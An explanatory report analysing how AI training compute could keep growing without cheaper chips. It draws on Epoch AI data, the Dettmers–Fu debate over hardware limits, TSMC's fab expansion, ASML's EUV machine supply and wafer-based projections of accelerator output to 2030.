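# Growing AI compute without better chips: factory expansion, longer chip lifetimes and the installed stock

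## What does it mean for computing to grow without better chips?

Compute usually means the amount of arithmetic used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and rate a chip by its FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does each second. Most AI compute comes from accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The largest individual uses of compute are frontier training runs, each of which trains one of the largest models of its time.

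The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. This growth came partly from developers using more chips for longer and partly from chips that did more work. If a dollar stopped buying more computing power each year, growth would have to come from using more chips, which would mean making more of them, building data centres to house them, keeping them in service longer and adding to the stock that owners already have.

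### More computing, or cheaper computing?

The dominant methods in AI improve with scale. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers in the field had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning through self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used far more computation beat systems built on expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

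Sutton attributes this pattern to the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation", which he treats as a generalisation of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). He argues that researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, but that it grows enormously in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

Sutton's essay claims that search and learning turn more computation into better results, and that more computation will arrive because it keeps getting cheaper. The first claim depends only on the quantity of computation. A chess program that examines more positions plays better, whatever each position costs. Price matters to the second claim because it determines who gets more computation and when. When the price falls, a laboratory on a constant budget gets more computation simply by waiting, which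 is why Sutton can call its arrival inevitable. If the price stays flat, more computation is not inevitable and comes only if somebody spends more or keeps old machines running.

Sutton writes that if a researcher's computation stayed constant, drawing on human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. If the price of computing stayed flat, a university group with a fixed grant would be close to that position, but a company that tripled its spending would not. Methods that depend on scale need more computing, and cheaper computing has been one way to supply it. The other ways cost money, so if the need grows exponentially while the price stays flat, total spending has to grow exponentially too.

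### The terms, and an identity

Price-performance is the FLOP/s a chip provides per inflation-adjusted dollar. In the flat-price scenario, price-performance stops improving, but buyers can still get as many chips as factories can make. Chips can still become more powerful, but only if their prices rise in proportion. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. In the flat-price scenario, a chip at 5.5 times the price would deliver only 5.5 times the performance, the same as spending the money on more of the older chips.

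The installed stock is the total computing power of all AI accelerators in working order at a given time. Because accelerators differ widely, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure each chip's computing power relative to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts chips using the peak 8-bit operations per second listed in their specifications. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that, by this count, buyers worldwide had acquired more than 15 million H100e when Epoch AI released the data in January 2026.

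Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a later estimate of roughly 20 million H100e sold in total by the end of 2025. Fewer were operating, because accelerators must first be installed in a data centre with power. About 16 million H100e were in operation at that date if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. This difference of about 4 million matters because the rest of the analysis depends on how much compute is operating.

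The compute of any training run then follows from four quantities:

compute of a training run = share of the stock used × stock × utilisation × duration

The share is the fraction of the world's accelerators that one developer assigns to the run. The stock is measured in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, and duration is the run's length in seconds. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at peak on 16-bit numbers. If a run of that size lasted 100 days at 20% utilisation (round numbers for illustration; xAI's real settings may have differed), it would occupy about 290,000 H100e, or just under 2% of a stock of 16 million.

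The identity is a product, so growth factors multiply. With the share and utilisation unchanged, tripling the stock and running 40% longer raises the compute of a run by a factor of 4.2. Neither the share nor utilisation can exceed 100%. Duration has no hard ceiling, though Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to run for more than about nine months. Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020, and on that trend they reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029).

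Leading developers can still increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. These figures include the chips that answer users' questions, so any single training run uses much less. The developers' shares are also rising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI went from about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold a fifth of the stock and their share grows by a third each year, it will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

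Over a long enough period, growth in compute has to come from growth in the stock of chips. Each year, buyers add computing capacity equal to their spending multiplied by price-performance, and owners retire some old chips. The stock can therefore grow because spending rises, price-performance improves, or chips last longer. The flat-price scenario rules out improvements in price-performance, but the stock can keep growing even if spending is constant, until retirements match purchases.

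### How much of recent growth came from better chips

Epoch AI measured the price-performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It added up the processing performance of all units sold across 24 kinds of accelerator, then divided the sum by what buyers paid for them in 2025 dollars. Price-performance rose from about 5.6×10^11 to about 1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. An exponential trend through the 12 quarters gives growth of about 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years.

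Computing power grew much faster than that. Emberson estimates growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short digest of the same analysis, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024.

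If new compute grew by a factor of 2.7 in a year and each dollar bought 1.49 times as much, then at a flat price of compute, that year's spending would have bought 2.7 / 1.49, or about 1.8 times as much as was installed the year before. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated with logarithms. Better chips supplied ln 1.49 / ln 2.7, or roughly 40% of the growth, and heavier spending supplied the rest.

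That 40% depends on the period chosen, because performance per dollar has risen unevenly. It rose only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300). Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The table repeats the division for several pairings of Epoch AI's figures, and its last two columns are calculated from those figures.

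| Growth in compute, per year | Growth in price-performance, per year | Growth left at a flat price | Part supplied by better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× (trend since 2022) | 1.49× (2023–2025 average) | 2.2× | 33% |
| 2.7× (newly installed, 2025) | 1.49× (2023–2025 average) | 1.8× | 40% |
| 2.5× (added each quarter, since 2024) | 1.49× (2023–2025 average) | 1.7× | 44% |
| 2.7× (newly installed, 2025) | 1.91× (2025 over 2024) | 1.4× | 65% |

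The 2.5× in the third row is Epoch AI's more recent figure for growth in the computing power that chip sellers add each quarter, down from about 6× in 2023. The last row probably overstates how much better chips contributed in 2025. Spending on the accelerators in Epoch AI's price data rose by a factor of about 1.6 that year, which would put the contribution of better chips closer to half of the growth. Part of the mismatch arises because Epoch AI measures price-performance in bit-operations and the stock in 8-bit operations. Overall, better chips seem to account for a third to a half of the growth, with 2025 near the top of that range or above it.

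All of these divisions assume that buyers would have spent the same money at a flat price. They might have spent less because the value was worse, or more because they needed the computing regardless. The period from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2024 is a limited test. Price-performance hardly moved, yet the computing power sold per quarter rose more than sevenfold by the same data, almost entirely because spending rose. Compute can therefore grow very fast at a flat price for a year or so. But that boom started from under $4 billion a quarter, just after ChatGPT had shown investors that there was a market, and a sevenfold rise would be harder to repeat from 2026 levels.

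Epoch AI's price measure covers only the purchase price of the accelerator card or module. It leaves out the rest of the server, the network, the building and the electricity, so it does not reflect savings from chips that use less power. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at close to manufacturing cost, which is what those companies pay, so the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside customer. They have little weight in the average because most of the money went to Nvidia, at prices that include its margins. Every chip has a single fixed price except the H100, which falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so the measure does not capture later discounts or spot prices.

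The measure also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real work never reaches. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared growth in peak capacity with growth on its own index of inference performance (inference is running a finished model). Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks step by step, grew 4.6 times, while capacity in peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The peak figures therefore missed a large part of the improvement for that kind of work. If price-performance as Epoch AI defines it stalled, some gains could continue, at least for a while.

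Growth in the compute used for a training run divides up differently from growth across the industry, because a run can also last longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the most compute-intensive models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69 times a year, run length 1.53 times, and the FLOP/s of each chip 1.41 times. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The three factors multiply to 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than the 4.17 times that Epoch AI finds for training compute directly, because the records for many models lack at least one factor. Utilisation rose about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had figures for it, and Epoch AI left it out.

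Without faster chips, compute would have grown about 3.0 times a year instead of 4.17. This is only a rough guide to growth if the price of computing stayed flat, because the 1.41-fold yearly gain removed here measures speed per chip, not speed per dollar, and buyers paid more for the faster chips. If training runs also stopped getting longer, as they may around 2027, the trend in chip numbers alone would give growth of 1.69 times a year. Developers could add chips faster to compensate, but they would need a larger share of the installed stock or faster growth in the stock itself.

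### Why some researchers expect a stall

The case for a stall is that improvements in chip factories no longer give buyers cheaper useful computing, though nobody in this debate says that the factories have stopped improving. The bluntest advocate of this view is Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods for running AI models on low-precision numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he wrote that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that what followed was a series of one-off features.

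He argues that a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can combine them, and that smaller transistors improve the combining much faster than the fetching. He says memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Designers could easily add far more arithmetic units, but memory could not supply them with numbers fast enough, so the extra FLOP/s would be useless.

Dettmers argues that recent gains came from tricks that each work once. These include 16-bit numbers in place of longer ones, circuits specialised for the matrix multiplications of AI, high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips that feed the processor quickly), and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of a number roughly doubles how many a chip can handle per second, but a designer who has gone from 16 bits to 4 has very few halvings left. Dettmers argues that any further change in number formats trades memory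 against speed, with no net gain. He expects improvements to the whole rack, the cabinet of linked chips, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers concludes that scaling can no longer rely on Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. He argues that steady gains in AI performance take exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers paid roughly linear costs for linear progress. Now they pay exponential costs, and he gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

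Epoch AI's data do not fit a literal peak in 2018. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. Shorter number formats cannot directly explain the rise, because Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. The gain also appears when comparing Nvidia chips alone, which excludes the effect of buyers switching vendors. The GB300 offers about 3.6 times the performance per dollar of the 2020 A100, a gain of close to 30% a year.

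Dettmers has possible answers, and the data do not rule out all of them. He thinks peak speed is misleading because it ignores whether memory can keep up. Epoch AI's finding on agents is evidence against that answer, because measured capacity grew faster than peak capacity, though he could attribute some of this to the rack-level gains that he expects to end soon. The training data also hint at an early burst, since Epoch AI finds that speed per chip grew 1.6 times a year when the series starts in 2017 and 1.4 times a year when it starts in 2018. And a series of one-off features looks like steady progress in any chart until the features run out. Epoch AI's numbers are therefore evidence against his account of the past but provide little evidence about his forecast. The first real evidence on the forecast will come from Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Epoch AI's figures for the quarter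 that ended in July 2026 did not yet include any Rubin sales.

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers within days. Fu also leads work on low-level GPU code at Together AI, which has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells AI computing. In the company's summary of his reply, *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the hardware faces real constraints but says developers use it poorly. Leading training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often stays below 10%. He adds that current models were trained on older hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 latest-generation chips had hardly begun to show in results.

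Both points concern the identity more than the chips. Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% would triple the compute of a run with no extra hardware, about as much as a year of growth in the stock. But this could happen only once, so it is a one-off in Dettmers's sense. The lag between buying chips and releasing models trained on them delays the effects of a stall but doesn't prevent it. When the two men discussed their essays on the investor Matt Turck's podcast (Turck 2026, *The End of GPU Scaling?*), Dettmers again argued from memory movement and Fu from utilisation and the lag, so they were partly arguing about different things.

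Dettmers forecasts one or two more years of scaling and calls further improvement physically infeasible, but his essay doesn't estimate how fast spending, factories or power supplies can grow, and Fu's reply doesn't fill that gap. Even if Dettmers is right about the chips, exponential costs end scaling only when one of these can no longer keep pace. At the recent rates of spending, a flat price for compute would have cut growth in new compute from 2.7 times a year to somewhere between 1.4 and 1.8. That is a sharp slowdown, but new compute would still have grown substantially each year, provided that factories could make the extra chips.

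## How fast can the output of AI processors be raised?

Chip factories work in wafers, thin discs of silicon on which they print many copies of a chip before cutting them apart. Their output of AI processors is a product of four quantities:

AI processors per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield × AI's share of the wafers

Yield is the fraction of chips that work. The number of chips per wafer depends on chip size, and each chip's computing power depends partly on its node, or manufacturing generation. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest contract chipmaker, calls its recent nodes N7, N5, N3 and N2, where a lower number means smaller transistors.

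*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that smartphone chips will take 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. By its calculation, a quarter of those wafers could instead supply about 0.7 million of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. That is about 6.4 Rubin GPUs or 14 TPUs per wafer, presumably after subtracting the chips that fail. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a Rubin GPU does about 5,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly five times as many as an H100. One N3 wafer would then supply about 32 H100e.

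If chips stop improving, that figure stays near 32. Yield and AI's share can rise, but neither can pass 100%, so only the number of wafers can keep growing.

### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

AI companies can get more wafers without any new factories if phone and PC makers get fewer. By one estimate, the four largest AI chip designers in 2025 used only about 12% of the world's output of advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. On that measure, their output could in principle grow about eightfold if they took the world's entire advanced logic output.

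The reserve of non-AI capacity is much smaller on N3, the node that matters most in 2026. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving their main AI chips to N3, which until now mostly served phones and PCs. In the SemiAnalysis model, AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators, the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that accompany them and networking chips. That increase in share would give AI about 45% more N3 wafers even if TSMC added no capacity. Going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16% and would end production of N3 phone chips.

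Past growth relied heavily on AI customers taking a larger share of capacity. TSMC expects its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82% a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026), which drew on the company's technology symposium. TSMC's combined N3 and N5 capacity is growing 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, or 2.4-fold in four years. If all the AI wafers came from those two nodes, the remaining factor of about 4.5 came from AI customers' larger share. This division is rough, since some early accelerators used N7, but it suggests that well over half of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from a shift that must end once AI customers use all of the capacity.

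The reserve of advanced chipmaking capacity not yet used for AI would last longer across all advanced nodes than on N3 alone. Suppose AI's share of all advanced logic was 12% in 2025, its wafers keep growing 82% a year and total advanced capacity keeps growing 25%. The share would reach about 37% in 2028 and 78% in 2030, and would hit 100% in 2031. On N3 alone, the reserve is nearly gone in 2027, which is the date that matters to buyers who insist on the best chips. In the flat-price scenario, buyers have less reason to insist, because a newer node no longer gives them more computing for their money. They could then use the larger reserve, provided that designers can make good AI chips on the older nodes.

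Patel thinks AI has little capacity left to take over from phones and PCs. He argues that these used to account for most of the semiconductor industry, which gave AI room to grow, but that Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. He says that Apple, which took the vast majority of N3 in 2025, is moving to N2. This frees N3 wafers for AI, but it also fills the newest factories with phone chips, and AI designers will want N2 later. He adds that TSMC prefers to give wafers to CPUs over AI accelerators because it sees the CPU business as steadier. TSMC says it does not favour any of its customers.

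TSMC's sales partly support his claim. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and CPUs, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%. Because AI chips sell at higher prices, phones probably take more than 21% of the wafers.

More expensive memory is raising phone prices, and a resulting fall in sales could speed up the shift of wafers to AI. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that forecasts would change to a decline in phone sales of more than 10%. They calculated that moving 5% of smartphone wafers to AI would give about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs in 2026, and moving 25% would give the 0.7 million mentioned above. If phones take no more than the roughly 40% of N3 output that AI doesn't use, total N3 output is at least about 1.1 million wafers, of which AI uses at least about 650,000. The 25% case would therefore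 raise AI's N3 wafers by about 17% at most. That would help a company short of chips, but it is small compared with growth of 82% a year.

### What it takes to build a factory

Additional wafers come from new factories, called fabs. A builder first puts up the shell and the cleanroom, a hall with air clean enough for printing features a few nanometres wide. The builder then installs the tools, and engineers tune and test them until the line reliably makes working chips, a stage called qualification. Finally, the fab raises its output over many months, which is called the ramp. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that building a fab takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another one to two, so a decision to build now yields full output in three to five years.

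Cleanroom space was the bottleneck in early 2026. TSMC had customers and money, but Chiam and colleagues say it lacked floor space for more N3 tools. They expected it to fall short of demand for two years. Meanwhile, TSMC was getting so much output from its existing lines that they forecast effective N3 utilization above 100% of rated capacity in the second half of the year.

Installing and qualifying the tools also takes a long time. In April 2026 TSMC said that it had finished constructing its second Arizona fab, and it now expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, at least 15 months after the building was finished. TSMC says that AI software that compares and adjusts machine settings has cut the time needed to validate new tools and reach high-volume production by more than 20%.

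Developing a new node adds years to an expansion. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a technology such as A14, the node after N2, takes five to seven years to go from the start of development to high-volume production. Without better chips, manufacturers would skip that development and build more copies of fabs that already work, which should make expansion quicker and less risky. TSMC has started to build more capacity for an existing node. It used to stop adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target, but in April 2026, more than three years after N3 entered volume production, it announced plans for three more N3 fabs. It has since added a fourth to the plan.

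| N3 fab | State in October 2026 | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | on schedule | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | built, tools moving in | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further fab | newly announced | first half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | on track, according to TSMC | 2028 |

These dates come from the transcript of TSMC's October call in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese news report. The newly announced Tainan fab is due to reach volume production in less than two years, which is faster than Wei's rule of thumb, so TSMC has probably prepared some of the site already. The Japanese date looks the least certain, because earlier in 2026 Tom's Hardware listed construction there as stalled.

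### How much TSMC is building

TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion, raised it in July to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and kept that range in October (*TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, Focus Taiwan, 2026). The company spent $101 billion over the previous three years, so the 2026 budget is about 1.8 times the average of those years. Between 70% and 80% of the 2026 budget goes to advanced nodes. TSMC has published no figure for 2027, but analysts' forecasts average $75 billion according to Bloomberg, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

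In the October transcript, Wei counts nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide, with 13 advanced-node and packaging fabs coming in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. The summary in the same news report gives nearly 25 projects, but the lower number fits the breakdown and also appears in 周 (2026), *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the planned total there to $265 billion. Wei gave no timetable and said the schedule would depend on the market.

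Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC built or converted nine fab phases (sections of a fab that come into use separately) a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. At a constant nine a year, TSMC would add the same amount of capacity each year, so percentage growth would fall as the total rose. To keep capacity growing 25% a year, it would have to build 25% more each year than the year before.

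TSMC is cautious partly because it doesn't take its customers' forecasts at face value. Wei said in July that he believes each customer individually, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives plan aggressively. TSMC therefore lowers the total. It also checks that customers are building the data centres, so that its chips don't end up in a warehouse. Patel says suppliers all along the chain are similarly cautious, each building somewhat less than its customer wants. As a result, factories respond late to rising demand, even when buyers would pay for more. Wei still expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he said it could dip along the way.

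### A new node's ramp and total output

TSMC plans to raise capacity for N2 and its close relative A16 by 70% a year through 2028. It expects N2's first-year capacity to be 45% higher than that of the first version of N3. Tom's Hardware infers from earlier press reports about N3 that N2 capacity will reach around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 70% annual growth, it would reach about 150,000 by the end of 2027 and 260,000 a year later. In October TSMC said that its yearly N2 capacity would more than double in 2027.

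These figures are a poor guide to how fast computing could grow if chips stopped improving. Every new node starts near zero, so its early growth is always fast, and some of its wafers replace wafers on older nodes. When a phone chip moves from N3 to N2, it adds to the N2 count and frees an N3 wafer for another customer. As long as each node brings better chips, the growth of the newest one is a good sign of what buyers will get. But if an N2 wafer gives no more computing per dollar than an N3 wafer, the total output of all nodes good enough for AI matters instead.

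TSMC's total advanced capacity grows more slowly than N2 alone. If N2 made up a quarter of that capacity and grew 70% while N3 and N5 grew 25%, the total would grow about 36%, and the rate would fall as N2 matured. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers across all nodes in the third quarter of 2026, about 10% more than in the quarter before. That pace would exceed 36% a year if sustained, but one quarter's rise may come from fuller use of existing lines, and most of these wafers are on older nodes. By the estimate above, N3 accounts for only about 6% of them.

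TSMC is also converting N5 lines to N3, which is fairly cheap because N3 reuses 85% to 90% of N5's tools. If chips made on N3 are better, conversion is one of the quickest ways to raise AI output. But each converted line stops making N5 wafers, so conversion adds almost no total capacity. In the flat-price scenario, there is little reason to convert except to serve customers whose designs need N3.

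### Older nodes and other manufacturers

In the March interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why the industry could not go back to its 7-nanometre fabs. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while a single Blackwell chip made on a newer node does a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that gain comes from better design, which engineers could apply to 7 nm chips. Patel guessed that a 7 nm wafer might provide half the computing power of a newer one, and that factories could make about as many 7 nm wafers as newer ones.

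Dylan Patel agreed that the industry might do this if it became desperate enough for computing, but he thinks the loss would be much larger than half. Large models run on hundreds of chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second to a neighbouring chip, and around a tenth of that between racks. An older node fits less computing on each chip, so more of the data has to travel over the slower links between chips. He cites a roughly 20-fold performance gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations when they serve two large Chinese models at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, although their raw speeds differ only two- or threefold.

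The comparison of Hopper and Blackwell is good evidence that system design matters more than peak speed, but weak evidence about how much the node matters. Both chips use the same node, so the gap between them came from networking and other design changes. Engineers could copy only some of these changes onto 7 nm chips. They could also join more chips in one package, as Huawei does, but this works on newer nodes as well. A modern 7 nm chip would also use more electricity for the same work. Old nodes therefore look like a real but inferior reserve, which would be more useful than it is today if new chips stopped getting cheaper.

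Samsung and Intel are TSMC's only competitors in making leading-edge chips for other companies, and both are gaining some business from TSMC's shortage. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which it shares with TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. The US government backs Intel. Neither adds much supply yet. Tom's Hardware estimates that Intel's newest factory, Fab 52, will make around 40,000 wafers a month at full capacity, less than half of what it expects from TSMC's N2 process in N2's first full year. It also estimates that TSMC earned more than 17 times as much from N3 and N5 in 2025 as Intel did from comparable processes.

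Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build together, is far more ambitious. Patel says that Musk wants a million wafers a month, which no company makes on any single node today. Wei responded in April that there are no shortcuts. By the durations he gave, a fab that breaks ground at the end of 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031 if its owner already knows how to run one. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and that TSMC would have to operate any such plant. An agreement would provide the necessary experience, but Terafab would still need the same scarce machines as other chipmakers.

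### The supply of EUV machines

The scarcest of these are extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print a chip's finest layers by projecting the pattern of a stencil, called a mask, onto the wafer with light of 13.5 nanometres wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

Patel estimates that producing a gigawatt of new AI chips a year occupies about 3.5 EUV machines. He calculates that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin systems takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Each N3 wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, so the N3 wafers alone need 1.1 million. The N5 and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 exposures a year.

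Patel estimated that the chip industry had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026, and he expected ASML to ship about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines made nothing else. This is one analyst's estimate in round numbers, and it ignores improvements in the speed of the machines.

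ASML has since raised its plans. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Both increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, reaching Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. Adding these machines to his starting fleet gives 510 to 560 at the end of 2028. The fleet would then reach about 730 to 780 by the end of 2030 if ASML stayed at 110 machines a year, or about 840 to 890 if it kept raising capacity by 30% a year.

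Output is limited by the growth of the EUV fleet, which is slower than the growth of ASML's shipments. ASML expects to ship over 50% more EUV systems in 2026 than in 2025, but most of the machines that will print chips in 2027 are already in fabs. Under both Patel's forecast and the most generous reading of ASML's plans, the fleet grows between 20% and 26% a year up to 2030. If upgrades also raised the fleet's average speed by an illustrative 5% a year, its capacity would grow by just over 30% a year at the top of that range.

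| What grows | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC wafers for AI accelerators | about 82% | 2022–2026 |
| TSMC capacity on N2 and A16 | 70% | through 2028 |
| ASML's EUV output, as planned | 30% | 2026–2028 |
| TSMC capacity on N3 and N5 | 25% | 2022–2027 |
| World fleet of EUV machines (calculated) | 20–26% | 2025–2030 |

ASML could in theory build machines much faster, but spending more wouldn't quickly raise its output. AI companies could afford to pay far more for each machine, since Patel estimates that 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion and the gigawatt of AI computing capacity they serve costs about $50 billion. However, the light source comes from San Diego, one of the moving stages from Connecticut, and the optics from the German firm Zeiss, which Patel guesses has fewer than a thousand people on this work. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart,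 flies it to the customer, then rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months.

In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. But in October its finance chief called the supply of equipment tight, and in the same week ASML said it would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, as CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reported. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML has broken ground on an expansion in Eindhoven, but won't finish the first phase until 2029. Until then it plans to upgrade the machines in customers' fabs and sell faster new ones.

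Chipmakers can't use the whole fleet of machines for AI logic chips either. Memory makers, whose products AI also needs, accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Patel's figure of 3.5 machines includes those needed to make the memory that goes with the processors, but phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need both logic and memory chips.

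### Would output keep scaling to 2030?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel of experts, judged that chip production was unlikely to stop scaling before 2030. This view is based on a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is around 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Power was a tighter constraint than chips in the analysis. Epoch AI expected factories to be able to supply about 100 million H100e (range 20 million to 400 million) for a single run, enough for 9×10^29 FLOP.

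These numbers include better hardware as well as more of it. One way to remove the improvement is to divide by the trend in price-performance, which has risen 49% a year. Without that gain from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, the same money would buy about a fifth as much computing. That reduces the 100 million H100e to about 20 million, and the largest run that chips allow to about 1.8×10^29 FLOP. A run of that size is close to what Epoch AI called feasible, but chip supply no longer has any margin over power. The result is also at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, so any further shortfall would make chips the binding limit.

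Counting wafers gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that buyers acquired about 13 million H100e in 2025, and growth of 1.8 times, the rate at a flat price, would put 2026 at about 25 million. From there, a slow path and a fast path seem reasonable:

- On the slow path, AI's share of wafers follows the SemiAnalysis model for N3, reaches its limit in 2028, and total capacity grows 25% a year throughout. Yearly output rises about fourfold by 2030, to roughly 100 million H100e.
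- On the fast path, AI can keep taking wafers from other users on all the advanced nodes, and output grows 1.8 times every year. It reaches about 260 million H100e in 2030.

Over the five years, factories would make about 320 million H100e on the slow path and 560 million on the fast one. A run that needs 20 million would use 4% to 6% of them, well below the 10% to 15% of the world's compute that OpenAI already uses. So the panel's judgement holds without better chips, at least for the number of processors.

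The EUV estimate makes the fast path look less feasible. At 32 H100e per wafer and 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, a gigawatt of Rubin systems holds at most about 1.8 million H100e, and probably fewer because some of the N3 wafers become CPUs and networking chips. The fast path would then need around 150 gigawatts of new chips in 2030, which would occupy some 520 EUV machines, or 60% to 70% of the fleet. The slow path would need about a quarter of the fleet. AI could get 60% or more of EUV capacity only if makers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers gave up most of their advanced chips, so output in 2030 is more likely to fall between the two paths than on the fast one.

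On either path, output in 2030 is far below what the recent trend would give. Growth of 2.7 times a year would multiply yearly output by about 53 in four years, while the slow path multiplies it by 4 and the fast path by about 10. Growth at the end of each path is also slower than the average, because once AI has taken the capacity other users will give up, its output can grow only as fast as total capacity. At 20% to 26% a year, output doubles about every three to four years.

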